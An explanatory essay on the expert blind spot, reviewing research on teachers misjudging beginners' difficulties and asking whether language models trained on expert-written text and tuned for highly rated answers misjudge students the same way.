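# The expert blind spot in language models: why models trained on expert text and tuned for highly rated answers may misjudge beginners

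## What the expert blind spot is, and how language models are trained

The expert blind spot is the tendency of people who know a subject well to misjudge what beginners find hard and which errors they make. Education researchers described it in teachers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now work as tutors and stand in for pupils when teachers practise or researchers try out test questions. Several groups have therefore asked whether the models have the same blind spot.

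A chemistry example shows what it would look like for a language model to share the expert blind spot. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used think-alouds, records of what learners say while they solve a problem. The problems were in stoichiometry, the arithmetic of how much of one substance a reaction makes from another. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was given a student's words and told to act as a novice and produce the next single utterance. When a student said "Two atoms", the model's output began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step", rebuilt the whole problem from its formula and worked through several steps from glucose to hydrogen. When another student said "Let's get the second hint", the model again gave a full solution, stating that one mole of glucose gives six moles of hydrogen, so the moles of hydrogen should be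 divided by six.

That reasoning is fine as an answer to the chemistry problem but a very poor guess at what a beginner would say next, because a student who has just asked for a hint does not have the solution.

### Blind spot, curse, misconception

*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes people whose advanced knowledge leads them to make assumptions about learning that conflict with how students perform. In one example, high-school mathematics teachers, who could do the algebra themselves, expected students to find equations easier than word problems, but students found word problems easier.

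A later formulation, by Nathan and Petrosino in 2003, also includes a cause in the definition. TCU's *My professor is too smart to teach us* quotes their claim that educators with advanced knowledge let the organising principles and formalisms of their discipline guide their teaching, when knowledge of novices should guide it. A language model might misjudge beginners for that reason or a different one, so it is safer to use "expert blind spot" only for the misjudgement and to argue about causes separately.

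The curse of knowledge is the broader bias of judging less informed people as if they shared one's own knowledge. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber coined the phrase in 1989, with markets in mind. The bias doesn't require expertise. For example, someone has it if they think a riddle is easy because they heard the answer a minute ago.

Writers on language models use "expert blind spot" more loosely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles*, apply it to models that keep answering correctly when told to answer as a weak student. Failing to perform below one's own level is different from misjudging someone else's level. A human expert can easily write wrong answers on purpose and still not know which wrong answers children give.

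A misconception is a stable wrong idea or procedure that produces predictable errors. For example, a child might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, and so answer 35 for 52 − 27 and 37 for 41 − 18. Anyone who knows the faulty rule can predict these answers. Slips, such as miscopying a digit, and guesses are not predictable in this way. Test writers use this predictability when they include 35 as a distractor, or wrong option, in a multiple-choice question about 52 − 27.

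*FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents an educational dataset for testing language models, treats knowing which wrong answers students find tempting as a different capability from knowing the subject. If that is right, a model's high score on a mathematics test does not show whether it understands the child who writes 35.

### How developers make a language model

Language models are trained in two stages. The first, pre-training, takes most of the time. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This happens trillions of times. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and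 conversations on web forums as typical training material. The result is a base model, which continues text as the many people who wrote its training data might.

A base model has no voice of its own and continues whatever text it is given. It will probably complete a textbook proof when given the first half. If it is given the opening of a forum post by someone stuck on homework, it should continue with the same confusion, as long as its training text included enough such posts.

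Marks and colleagues point out that predicting text well takes skill. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, a model needs some equivalent of long multiplication. By the same argument, if the text includes work by children who subtract the smaller digit from the larger, the model also needs that faulty rule to predict accurately what they write next. The prediction task itself doesn't favour correct mathematics over incorrect, so which one a model favours depends on the text it is trained on.

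Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers feed in dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model's parameters to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the developers want. Marks and colleagues describe this as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full record of both stages, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. General pre-training ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 100 billion tokens followed, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training had three steps:

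- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Where the examples show it following instructions, the usual name is instruction tuning.
- Preference tuning, in which the model sees a better and a worse response to the same request, and training makes the better one more probable.
- Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For many of the mathematics and coding tasks, a program can check the result.

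Training the base version of the larger Olmo model took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days. Post-training matters more than its length suggests, because every reply users see comes from a model that has gone through it.

Preference tuning requires a person or a model to judge which response is better. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024), which the company has since replaced, describes the basic process, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers can also train a reward model, a second model that learns to imitate such judgements and can then score responses without human reviewers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's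 crowd workers. Under any such scheme, a reply containing a beginner's mistake will do poorly on accuracy unless the prompt asked for the mistake.

The stages of training now overlap. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Anthropic's training mix for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, and some of those models had presumably gone through post-training. A researcher who compares a recent base model with the assistant built from it is therefore no longer comparing a model trained only on human text with a tuned one.

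### A hypothesis in two parts

Borchers and colleagues suggest in one sentence of their introduction why a model might have an expert blind spot. Models learn largely from explanations by experts, and developers then tune them towards highly rated answers, so they may have trouble reflecting what novices get wrong.

People who already understand a subject write most of the explanations of it. A worked solution in a textbook, for example, goes from question to answer without the wrong turns a learner would take. A model trained on such text has few examples of beginner errors to imitate.

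The other possible cause is tuning. Training for highly rated answers makes the model less likely to reproduce any errors and hesitations it picked up from its training text, because raters prefer correct, complete replies.

Both claims may be true, but they lead to different predictions. If scarce text is the only cause, a base model should be about as bad at producing beginner errors as the assistant built from it, prompting should not help much, and fixing the problem would require data from real students. If tuning is the only cause, the base model should produce beginner errors more readily than the assistant does, and lighter tuning or the right prompt might bring them back. The tuning claim also requires the text claim to be partly false, since tuning cannot suppress errors that the model never learned.

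Borchers and colleagues did not test either claim. They ran GPT-4.1 and a smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, both already trained as assistants, and varied how much context the prompt contained but not how the models were trained. Such an experiment can show that a model's output differs from a beginner's speech, but not why. They attribute the result to training data outright in the abstract but only "potentially" in the discussion, and their evidence supports only the weaker wording. They also offer explanations that have little to do with who wrote the training text. Human beginners feel frustration, sometimes learn something in the middle of a problem, and have limited working memory, which makes them break off sentences halfway.

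Other papers from 2026 describe versions of the same idea. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, calls the difficulty the "competence paradox". *StudentSim* (2026) summarises the paradox as habits of reasoning and helpfulness overriding the instruction to be a learner with partial knowledge. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a model trained to be correct and helpful already has the knowledge the student is supposed to lack and uses it to fill the gap. *Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) starts from the same tension, calls its visible effect "competence leakage", and states that its exploratory analysis does not establish causes. The last three papers all cite the competence paradox as earlier work, so their agreement should not count as several independent findings.

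The HACHIMI-II version also raises the possibility, which the two-part hypothesis leaves out, that competence alone is enough to cause the blind spot. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for being right, without using expert text or human ratings. If that kind of training widens the gap between model and beginner, then neither expert text nor raters' preferences would be the main cause.

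### Playing a student and predicting one

Student simulation means using a model to stand in for a learner, and the phrase covers two tasks.

Playing a student, which some papers call emulation, means producing the words, answers or errors that a learner would produce. A typical prompt, from *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026), tells the model that it is a student learning mathematics who believes a given wrong answer is correct, supplies a teacher's feedback, and asks what the student would say. Predicting a student, which some papers call estimation, means stating how likely learners are to succeed or err, without acting as one. For example, a prompt might ask what percentage of eighth-graders will get a question right.

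A model can be bad at directly estimating how many pupils will answer a question correctly, but tolerable at simulating the pupils' answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a United States testing programme that publishes how real pupils did. When the researchers asked directly for the percentage of pupils who would succeed, the models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true percentages (between −0.14 and 0.14). When they had the models role-play 300 pupils at four skill levels and counted the correct answers, the correlation rose to between 0.40 and 0.78.

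Li and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. Across four sets of test questions, GPT-5's direct ratings of difficulty had an average correlation of 0.34 with real difficulty, which is weak but well above zero. But telling models to answer as a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one per cent. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models. Acquaye and colleagues also based their simulated pupils on the testing programme's own descriptions of each skill level, whereas Li and colleagues deliberately left the model to work out what a weak student is like. So the results need not conflict. But nobody could have inferred how well the models rate difficulty from how well they imitate students, or the reverse, and a claim that models "understand" or "fail to understand" students is hard to assess without knowing which task is meant.

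Calibration bias and correlation measure different errors in a model's predictions. Calibration bias is average predicted success minus average actual success, so a positive value means that the model overestimated the learners. If a model predicts that 70% of attempts will succeed and 40% do, the bias is 0.30. Correlation measures how well the model ranks the questions by difficulty. A model whose predictions were 20 points too high on every question would have a perfect correlation but a serious calibration bias of 0.20.

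### The Rasch model

Item difficulty is how hard a test question is for real test-takers, measured from their answers. The crudest measure is the share who get it right, but that share depends on who happened to sit the test. The Rasch model, the simplest member of a family of methods called item response theory, separates the two influences. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, on one common scale, and computes the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them:

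P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

For a person of ability 0 and a question of difficulty 1, the gap is −1, so the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or about 0.27. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5. To fit the model, a researcher searches for the abilities and difficulties that make an observed grid of right and wrong answers most probable.

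The test-takers can also be simulated pupils or language models. Acquaye and colleagues fitted the formula to their simulated pupils' answers and checked whether the resulting difficulties separated the questions real pupils find easy from those they find hard. Li and colleagues treated 21 language models as a class taking the test, measured which questions were hard for them, and compared that with which questions are hard for people.

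The Rasch model uses only whether each answer was right, so it doesn't distinguish a child who writes 35 for 52 − 27 from one who guesses 12. A simulated class can therefore reproduce the difficulty of a test while getting the misconceptions wrong, and something like this happened to Acquaye and colleagues. Their simulated pupils' most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31 to 47% of questions, depending on the language model. They call this modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for a question with four options. That baseline looks too low, because only three of the four options are wrong and picking among them at random would match a third of the time.

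## Why experts misjudge what beginners find hard

Much of the evidence that teachers have an expert blind spot comes from school algebra. Mitchell Nathan, Kenneth Koedinger and their colleagues asked teachers which problems students would find hard, and compared the teachers' predictions with how students did.

### One sum in six forms

In *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) used the same problem in three forms. In the story form, a waiter named Ted multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and finds that he earned $81.90. The task is to find his hourly wage. The "word equation" describes the same calculation without the story, as some number that is multiplied by 6 and then increased by 66 to give 81.90. The symbolic equation is x · 6 + 66 = 81.90.

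These three forms count as algebra because the unknown comes at the start of the calculation. Nathan and Koedinger also wrote three arithmetic versions, in which the unknown is the result. In those, the student starts with 81.90, subtracts 66 and divides by 6. The answer to all six problems is 2.65.

Two groups of students at an urban high school tried problems of all six types near the end of the school year. All were finishing a first algebra course or had taken one the year before. The table gives the share of problems they solved.

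| | Story | Word equation | Symbolic equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first group (76 students) | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| Arithmetic, second group (171 students) | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Algebra, first group | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Algebra, second group | 60% | 48% | 29% |

Algebra equations were the hardest type of problem for both groups, and students in the second group solved the story problems twice as often as the equations.

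The students' written work suggests why. A student given the story can work backwards, subtracting the $66 in tips from $81.90 and dividing the remaining $15.90 by 6 hours to get $2.65 an hour. Nathan and Koedinger call this unwinding. It requires neither x nor rules for moving terms across an equals sign, and students used it on more than half of the algebra stories. On algebra problems, students succeeded about 70% of the time with either unwinding or trial and error, but about half the time when they manipulated symbols. They left 30% of the algebra equations blank.

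Nathan and Koedinger then asked 67 grade 7 to 12 mathematics teachers to rank twelve such problems by how hard their students would find them. Most of the teachers (84%) correctly ranked algebra as harder than arithmetic, but they were much worse at judging how a problem's form affects its difficulty. Forty-nine per cent consistently ranked equations as easier than stories, and only eight of the 67 teachers consistently ranked equations as harder than both verbal forms. Seventy per cent thought the algebra word equation would be the hardest type.

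Thirty-five education researchers, recruited from an online discussion group about algebra teaching, ranked six of the problems slightly more accurately than the teachers did. On average, they correctly expected the arithmetic equation to be harder than the arithmetic story, but they made the same mistake as the teachers about algebra.

Later summaries make the teachers look worse than they were. *Confronting Teachers' Beliefs About Students' Algebra Development* (Nathan, 2004) reports that 76% of the 67 teachers wrongly predicted that equations would be easiest. In the original paper, 76% is the share who made a different mistake, ranking the two verbal algebra problems as harder than everything else.

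The teachers' overall accuracy is harder to judge. Nathan and Koedinger report a rank correlation of .61 between teachers' rankings and students' results, and conclude that teachers predicted much of what makes problems difficult. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair of problems, and 0 means that they agree on half.) The average ranks in the same paper show weaker agreement. Six problem types make 15 pairs, and the teachers' order matches that of the first group of students on only eight of them. The .61 may have been calculated from the twelve individual problems instead of the six types.

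### Did the textbooks teach them this?

The teachers' rankings agreed much better with the order of topics in the two textbook series that their school district used. The rank correlation was .867, which means the two orders agreed on 14 of 15 pairs. Both series taught symbolic arithmetic first, then arithmetic story problems, then symbolic algebra, and finally algebra story problems, which students were to translate into equations.

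Nathan and Koedinger call the assumption behind this order the symbol precedence view. If it were true, it should be rare for a student to manage arithmetic in words but fail at the same arithmetic in symbols. They checked this student by student. The symbols-first order fitted 62% of the first group and 46% of the second, and a words-first order fitted 91% and 88%. (Many students fitted both, because they had mastered everything, nothing, or all of the arithmetic and none of the algebra.)

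The teachers may have absorbed the textbook order from years of teaching it, rather than being blinded by their expertise. Nathan and Koedinger think this is likely, though they also suggest that teachers and textbook authors could share a view of how mathematics is learned. The rankings alone can't separate these explanations, because that requires comparing people who differ in how much mathematics they know.

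### More mathematics, worse predictions

Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, gave a similar ranking task to 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers. Nathan and colleagues report that the 30 middle school teachers' ranking had a correlation of .733 with students' results, which means the two agreed on the order of about 13 pairs out of 15. The correlation was zero for the 39 high school teachers, who had studied more mathematics at university. The high school teachers explained that equations were "pure math", whereas students had to understand the language of a word problem and translate it before starting on the mathematics. The middle school teachers had a higher opinion of students' intuitions and expected them to invent their own methods.

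This is what the blind spot hypothesis predicts, but the two groups of teachers differed in more than how much mathematics they had studied. They taught children of different ages, probably from different books. The student results also came from high school students, so the middle school teachers were predicting for pupils younger than those who had taken the test. And the middle school teachers made the best predictions even though elementary teachers usually study the least mathematics, so less mathematics does not always mean better predictions.

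*Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, published by Nathan and Anthony Petrosino in 2003, examines the role of subject knowledge more directly. They studied 48 people training to be secondary teachers, who had not yet spent years teaching from a textbook. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before moving on to word equations and story problems. This held regardless of their programme and whether they planned to teach mathematics.

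That makes it less likely that classroom habits explain everything. Textbooks could still be part of the explanation, because people who take more mathematics courses have also read more mathematics textbooks. The trainees also chose how much mathematics to study, so those who chose more may have preferred symbols from the start.

### When the equation really is easier

How badly the teachers did is also uncertain, because the advantage of story problems over equations depends on the problem and the student.

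Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, argue that the advantage does not come only from knowing about wages and tips. The table above supports them, since students found word equations easier than symbols even though the word equations had no story. In 2011 Julie Booth and Koedinger found the same advantage in every group of students they tested. But it is not universal. In the 1980s researchers found that Brazilian children who sold goods in street markets did arithmetic better in a practical context, but Baranes, Perry and Stigler (1989) generally did not find this effect in American third-graders.

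Equations can also be easier than story problems. Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008), in *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, gave problems to 153 students in college algebra courses. One problem was about a woman who pays $38.24 for jeans after a 15% discount and wants to know the original price. Unwinding, or working backward from the sale price, fails here because the discount is 15% of the unknown original price. The equation X − 0.15X = 38.24 is easier because the student can combine the two terms into 0.85X and divide, which gives about $44.99. Only 4% of students solved the story version, while 29% solved the equation. Students also did better with equations on the two other problems in which the unknown appeared twice.

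For simple problems, where the unknown appeared once, stories won on average. The results for single problems are less tidy:

| Simple problem | Story | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a doughnut: 7X + .12 = 2.57 | 80% | 79% |
| Waiter's wage: 6X + 46 = 65.50 | 71% | 80% |
| Lottery prize: (X − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50 | 83% | 23% |

Almost all of the advantage comes from the lottery problem, whose equation has a form that textbooks rarely use. On the waiter problem, these students did better with the equation. Koedinger and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn the language of algebra in pieces, and that the college students had learned the common form of equation but not the rare one.

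A teacher who expects equations to be easier is therefore right about harder problems, and may also be right about simple ones once students have had enough practice. The teachers misjudged beginners by describing an order of difficulty that appears later in a student's education, which is roughly what one would expect from people who were beginners long ago.

### Projecting one's own knowledge

Psychologists and economists have proposed several reasons why knowing more could make someone worse at judging people who know less. The most general is projection, which Raymond Nickerson described in a 1999 review. People guess what someone else knows by starting from what they know themselves and adjusting, usually too little, for the differences they are aware of.

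Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, put this into a formula. An informed person has to guess what uninformed people predicted:

informed person's guess = w × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − w) × (what the uninformed people predicted)

Suppose the uninformed group predicted that a company would earn $2.00 a share and it actually earned $3.00. Someone who can set the true figure aside will guess that the group said $2.00, so w is 0. Someone who assumes everybody could have predicted the true figure will guess $3.00, so w is 1. A guess of $2.50 gives a w of 0.5.

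In the experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted their 1980 earnings. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned a dollar each time they guessed the first group's average prediction to within 10%. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings even though this cost them money. Two more groups, who did not know the earnings, guessed the first group's predictions without any consistent error, so knowing the earnings caused the bias.

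The best-known demonstration of the effect is a song-tapping experiment from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Newton asked people to choose a famous song from a list of 25 and tap its rhythm for a listener, who had to name it. According to The Pastor's Workshop's retelling, *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. Another retelling, also titled *Tappers and Listeners*, adds that the tappers had predicted 50%. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, but listeners hear only the knocks.

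Some results of this kind have held up less well than others. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told Yale students a story in which Denise moves her sister Vicki's violin while Vicki is away. Students who knew where the violin had gone were more likely to say that Vicki would look there first, especially if it was a plausible place to look. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated the study in 2014, in seven experiments with large samples. They estimated that plausibility had less than half the effect found in the original study, small enough to cast doubt on its importance in everyday life.

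Researchers also disagree about what people project onto others. People may be unable to suppress the answer, or the question may just feel familiar. In a 2017 study by Birch and colleagues, seeing questions earlier without the answers was enough to make people think that more of their peers would know the answers. This effect of familiarity is a problem for teachers, who have seen the same questions every year.

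These participants had only one extra fact, such as a company's earnings or the name of a song, whereas a teacher's knowledge of algebra is a skill built up over years. Pamela Hinds studied a case closer to the teacher's in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). Hinds asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take over a complex task. In a second experiment, Hinds manipulated people's expertise instead of relying on what they already had. In both experiments, people with more expertise made worse predictions and tended to underestimate the time. Hinds suggested that people of intermediate skill might be the best judges, which fits the middle school teachers' good results.

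Projection explains calibration bias, such as the tappers' 50% estimate, better than it explains the algebra rankings. The algebra teachers got the order of difficulty wrong, but because they gave only rankings, nobody knows whether they also overestimated their students.

Projection might not produce that wrong order either. Koedinger and colleagues also tested 65 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, who averaged 719 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT. Even they did slightly better on simple story problems than on the matching equations, 97% against 91% in one case and 94% against 88% in another. If teachers are like these students and had projected their own success rates onto beginners, they would have correctly ranked stories as easier. They must have projected something else, perhaps how quick and tidy an equation feels to someone fluent in algebra, or relied on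 a theory of how students learn.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

With practice, many steps of a task become automatic. Nathan and colleagues point to studies in which experts and novices thought aloud while they worked. Novices go through each step deliberately and can remember it afterwards, while experts often don't remember the step and so can't report it.

Experts are unreliable writers of instructions because they leave out steps. Cognitive task analysis is a set of interview methods for recovering those steps, for instance by asking several experts about the same procedure and pressing them on each decision. Richard Clark and colleagues, who used it with surgeons, have estimated that experts leave out up to about 70% of the critical information when they describe a procedure unaided.

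Algebra has steps that experts take without noticing. An expert reads x · 6 + 66 as a product plus 66, but Koedinger and colleagues describe students who often added the 6 and the 66 first. When the same numbers appeared in a story about Ted's hours and tips, students never added his hours to his tips, because adding hours to dollars makes no sense. Other students subtracted a number from both sides of the plus sign instead of the equals sign. A teacher who no longer notices deciding which operation comes first, or which sign separates the two sides of an equation, will not see that students could get these decisions wrong.

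Experts' automation of steps would explain the wrong ranking better than projection does. Solving an equation involves more automatic steps than solving a story problem, so experts should underestimate the difficulty of equations in particular. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The think-aloud studies show that experts cannot report certain steps, and the error studies show that beginners fail at some steps that look automatic for experts. A researcher could test the explanation directly by measuring which steps a given teacher has automated and checking whether those are the ones the teacher misjudges. Neither the ranking studies nor the think-aloud studies did this.

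Expertise can also narrow the search for a solution. Nathan and colleagues cite 1998 work by Jennifer Wiley in which people who knew a subject well did worse than novices on certain tasks because their knowledge pushed them towards a familiar kind of answer. Similarly, a mathematics teacher who sees a word problem as an equation to write down may not think of unwinding.

### Knowledge organised by principle

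Experts and beginners also sort problems differently. In a 1981 study, Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked doctoral students in physics and undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course to group textbook problems. The undergraduates put problems with inclined planes together and problems with springs together. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law used to solve them, such as the conservation of energy.

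Someone who sees a subject this way naturally wants to teach the principle first, because everything else seems to follow from it. Nathan and colleagues give the New Math as an example. In the 1950s American academics rebuilt the school mathematics curriculum around set theory and number theory, the foundations that organised the subject at universities. They expected students to understand mathematics once they saw its logical structure. Nathan and colleagues blame the programme's failure on this expectation, though critics at the time also complained that teachers lacked proper training in the new material. The example is a good illustration, but it can't show that the mathematicians' expertise caused the failure.

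In a study described by Nathan and colleagues, Pamela Grossman compared six secondary school English teachers, all with strong knowledge of literature. Three had gone through a teacher education programme and three had not. Grossman asked them to choose readings for an imaginary ninth-grade class. The trained teachers took 78% of their texts from literature written for adolescents, and the untrained ones took 72% from the literary canon. Grossman wrote that the untrained teachers expected students to be as knowledgeable and interested as they remembered being themselves.

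Six people is a small sample, and choosing a canonical text is not the same as misjudging how hard it is. But all six knew literature well, and the two groups still differed for reasons other than how much they knew, so strong subject knowledge does not have to lead to teaching that ignores the learner.

### What reduces the bias

Telling people about the bias doesn't help much. Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell found in 1996 that an explicit warning failed to reduce it. Hinds tried techniques meant to stop experts from underestimating how long novices would take, but those had little effect either.

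Camerer and colleagues paid all their informed students for accuracy, but the bias remained. Students who were also told the correct answer after every guess did no better than the rest. The bias fell only when informed students traded assets whose value depended on the uninformed group's predictions. Trading cut the bias in their judgements by about half, but the fall was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies, and schools have no equivalent of this market.

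Showing teachers what students do seems more promising. Nathan ran a morning workshop for five high school algebra teachers in an urban district. The teachers first ranked the six kinds of problem, and their average ranking correlated .9 with the symbols-first order. The workshop leaders then showed them that other teachers and researchers made the same predictions, so that nobody would feel singled out. Next, the leaders presented real student work, including common conceptual errors, how often each occurred, and the informal methods students used successfully on word problems. Finally, the teachers scored four examples of student work.

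About a month later the teachers ranked problems again by post. The correlation between their rankings and the symbols-first order had fallen to .15, and the correlation with the words-first order was .88. Their written reasons also mentioned more of the trouble students have with formal notation.

This is a large change, but the study had no control group and only five volunteers. The teachers had also seen the right answer, because the workshop included student results for the same kinds of problem. They may have learned only that one fact about algebra and be no better at predicting what students find hard in geometry. However, the students in the earnings experiment also heard the right answer repeatedly and did not improve. One difference is that each of those answers was about a different company and came without a reason. The teachers saw how and why students went wrong, and a reason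 can apply to more than one problem.

### Knowing the subject and knowing how learners get it wrong

The educational psychologist Lee Shulman introduced the term "pedagogical content knowledge" in 1986 for the knowledge of a subject that a person needs to teach it, such as how to illustrate an idea, which mistakes learners make, and why they make them. This knowledge is easy to confuse with knowing the subject. Nathan (2005), in *Rethinking Formalisms in Formal Education*, argues that many educators believe subject expertise is enough to teach well.

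Knowing that students struggle is also not enough. Erbas (2004) interviewed and observed two teachers of first-year algebra. Both recognised that their students had difficulties, but they had only a narrow knowledge of why the difficulties arose and how to respond.

Subject knowledge is still useful in the classroom. Robertson and Goodhew, in *Exploring the role of content knowledge in responsive teaching*, argue from classroom observations that it helps teachers draw out students' ideas and notice where those ideas connect with the discipline. A teacher who knows little physics will probably miss the half-correct idea in a student's confused answer. Subject knowledge causes problems when teachers have to rely on it in place of knowledge about learners.

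In a 2013 study of 181 middle school science teachers and their 9,556 students, Philip Sadler and colleagues separately measured teachers' knowledge of science and their knowledge of students' misconceptions. Teachers and students answered the same multiple-choice questions, and teachers also predicted students' most common wrong answer to each. On questions without a popular wrong answer, students learned more if their teacher simply knew the right answer. On questions with a very popular wrong answer, students gained much more if their teacher could also identify that answer than if the teacher knew only the right one.

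The teachers who could name the common errors may also have been better teachers in other ways, since that knowledge wasn't randomly assigned. But generally better teachers should have had an advantage on every question, and this advantage appeared on questions where students had a misconception to overcome.

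## What training text teaches a model about beginners

Science teachers can find out which wrong answers are common among their pupils by marking their work. During pre-training, a language model can learn about beginners only from text.

The first half of the hypothesis therefore holds only if training text contains little writing by beginners and models do not learn during training what errors beginners make. Developers' records partly support the first condition, but tests of models mostly count against the second.

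### What next-word training copies

At each step of pre-training, the training program computes a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaged over every place where the same context occurs, the penalty is

average penalty = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

Here q(x) is the share of times the text continues with token x, and p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The penalty is smallest when p(x) equals q(x) for every token, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text.

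To return to 52 − 27 with invented numbers, suppose the training text contains "52 − 27 =" 1,000 times, followed by 25 in 990 cases and by 35 in ten. A well-trained model will give 35 a probability of about 1%. Perhaps a fifth of seven-year-olds would write 35, but they do their subtraction on paper, which never reaches the training set.

Context can make up for this. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases come from posts in which a pupil asks for help, and all ten 35s are among them. The model can then learn to give 35 a probability of 20% in a pupil's post and almost none in a textbook. So a small share of beginner text can still teach a model a lot, provided there is enough of it and something in the text shows that a beginner is writing. Even 1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be 59 billion tokens. A 35 with nothing around it to show that a beginner wrote it is less useful, because it only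 makes the model slightly more likely to predict 35 everywhere.

Some of what beginners do is rarely written down. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), a paper on making pre-training more efficient, describes web text as a compressed version of the thinking behind it, with the reasoning steps usually left out. That is true of most people's writing, expert or not. A student who abandons an approach after two lines will probably delete them. The chemistry think-alouds that Borchers and colleagues used exist only because researchers set out to record them, and ten students produced just 630 utterances.

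If models are bad at sounding like those students, a plausible reason is that such records are scarce. Scarcity is a less plausible reason for models not knowing common wrong answers, because people do write those down.

### Who wrote the text?

Olmo 3's corpus is published, and Ettinger and colleagues report that web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in general pre-training, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Most of the rest is web pages about mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

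Whether experts wrote the text therefore depends mainly on the web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to sort 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 formats. They measured how the mixture changes when a quality filter keeps only the highest-scoring pages. The table shows the results for seven formats under two well-known filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

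| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Professional non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

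Knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing are the formats in which people who understand something usually explain it to people who don't. Together they make up only 9.9% of the unfiltered text. FineWeb-Edu raises that to 31.6%, and DCLM to 16.9%.

So the raw web is hard to describe as expert explanation, and how well that description fits a training corpus depends on how it was filtered. Even then, these labels record a page's format, not how much its author knew. A personal blog might belong to a physics professor or to someone in their first month of learning Python. Nobody seems to have measured what share of a training corpus beginners wrote, so "largely expert-authored" is only a reasonable impression.

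### What quality filters keep and drop

The two filters treat comment sections in opposite ways because their makers defined quality differently. For FineWeb-Edu, a Llama 3 model scored web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. Under the instructions given in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a page with disorganised, incoherent writing can still earn a second point, but the third requires coherence. A small classifier then learned to imitate these scores so that it could process the whole web, and developers usually keep pages that score at least three. A confused homework question would probably score below three because it would be of little use for teaching.

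DCLM's filter instead selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Ettinger and colleagues followed this approach for Olmo 3, taking their examples of good text from three collections of chatbot data and from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A beginner's question has a decent chance of passing such a filter, at least if a good answer follows it.

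Olmo 3's developers also used the scores to decide how often to repeat a page. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and include the top 5% seven times.

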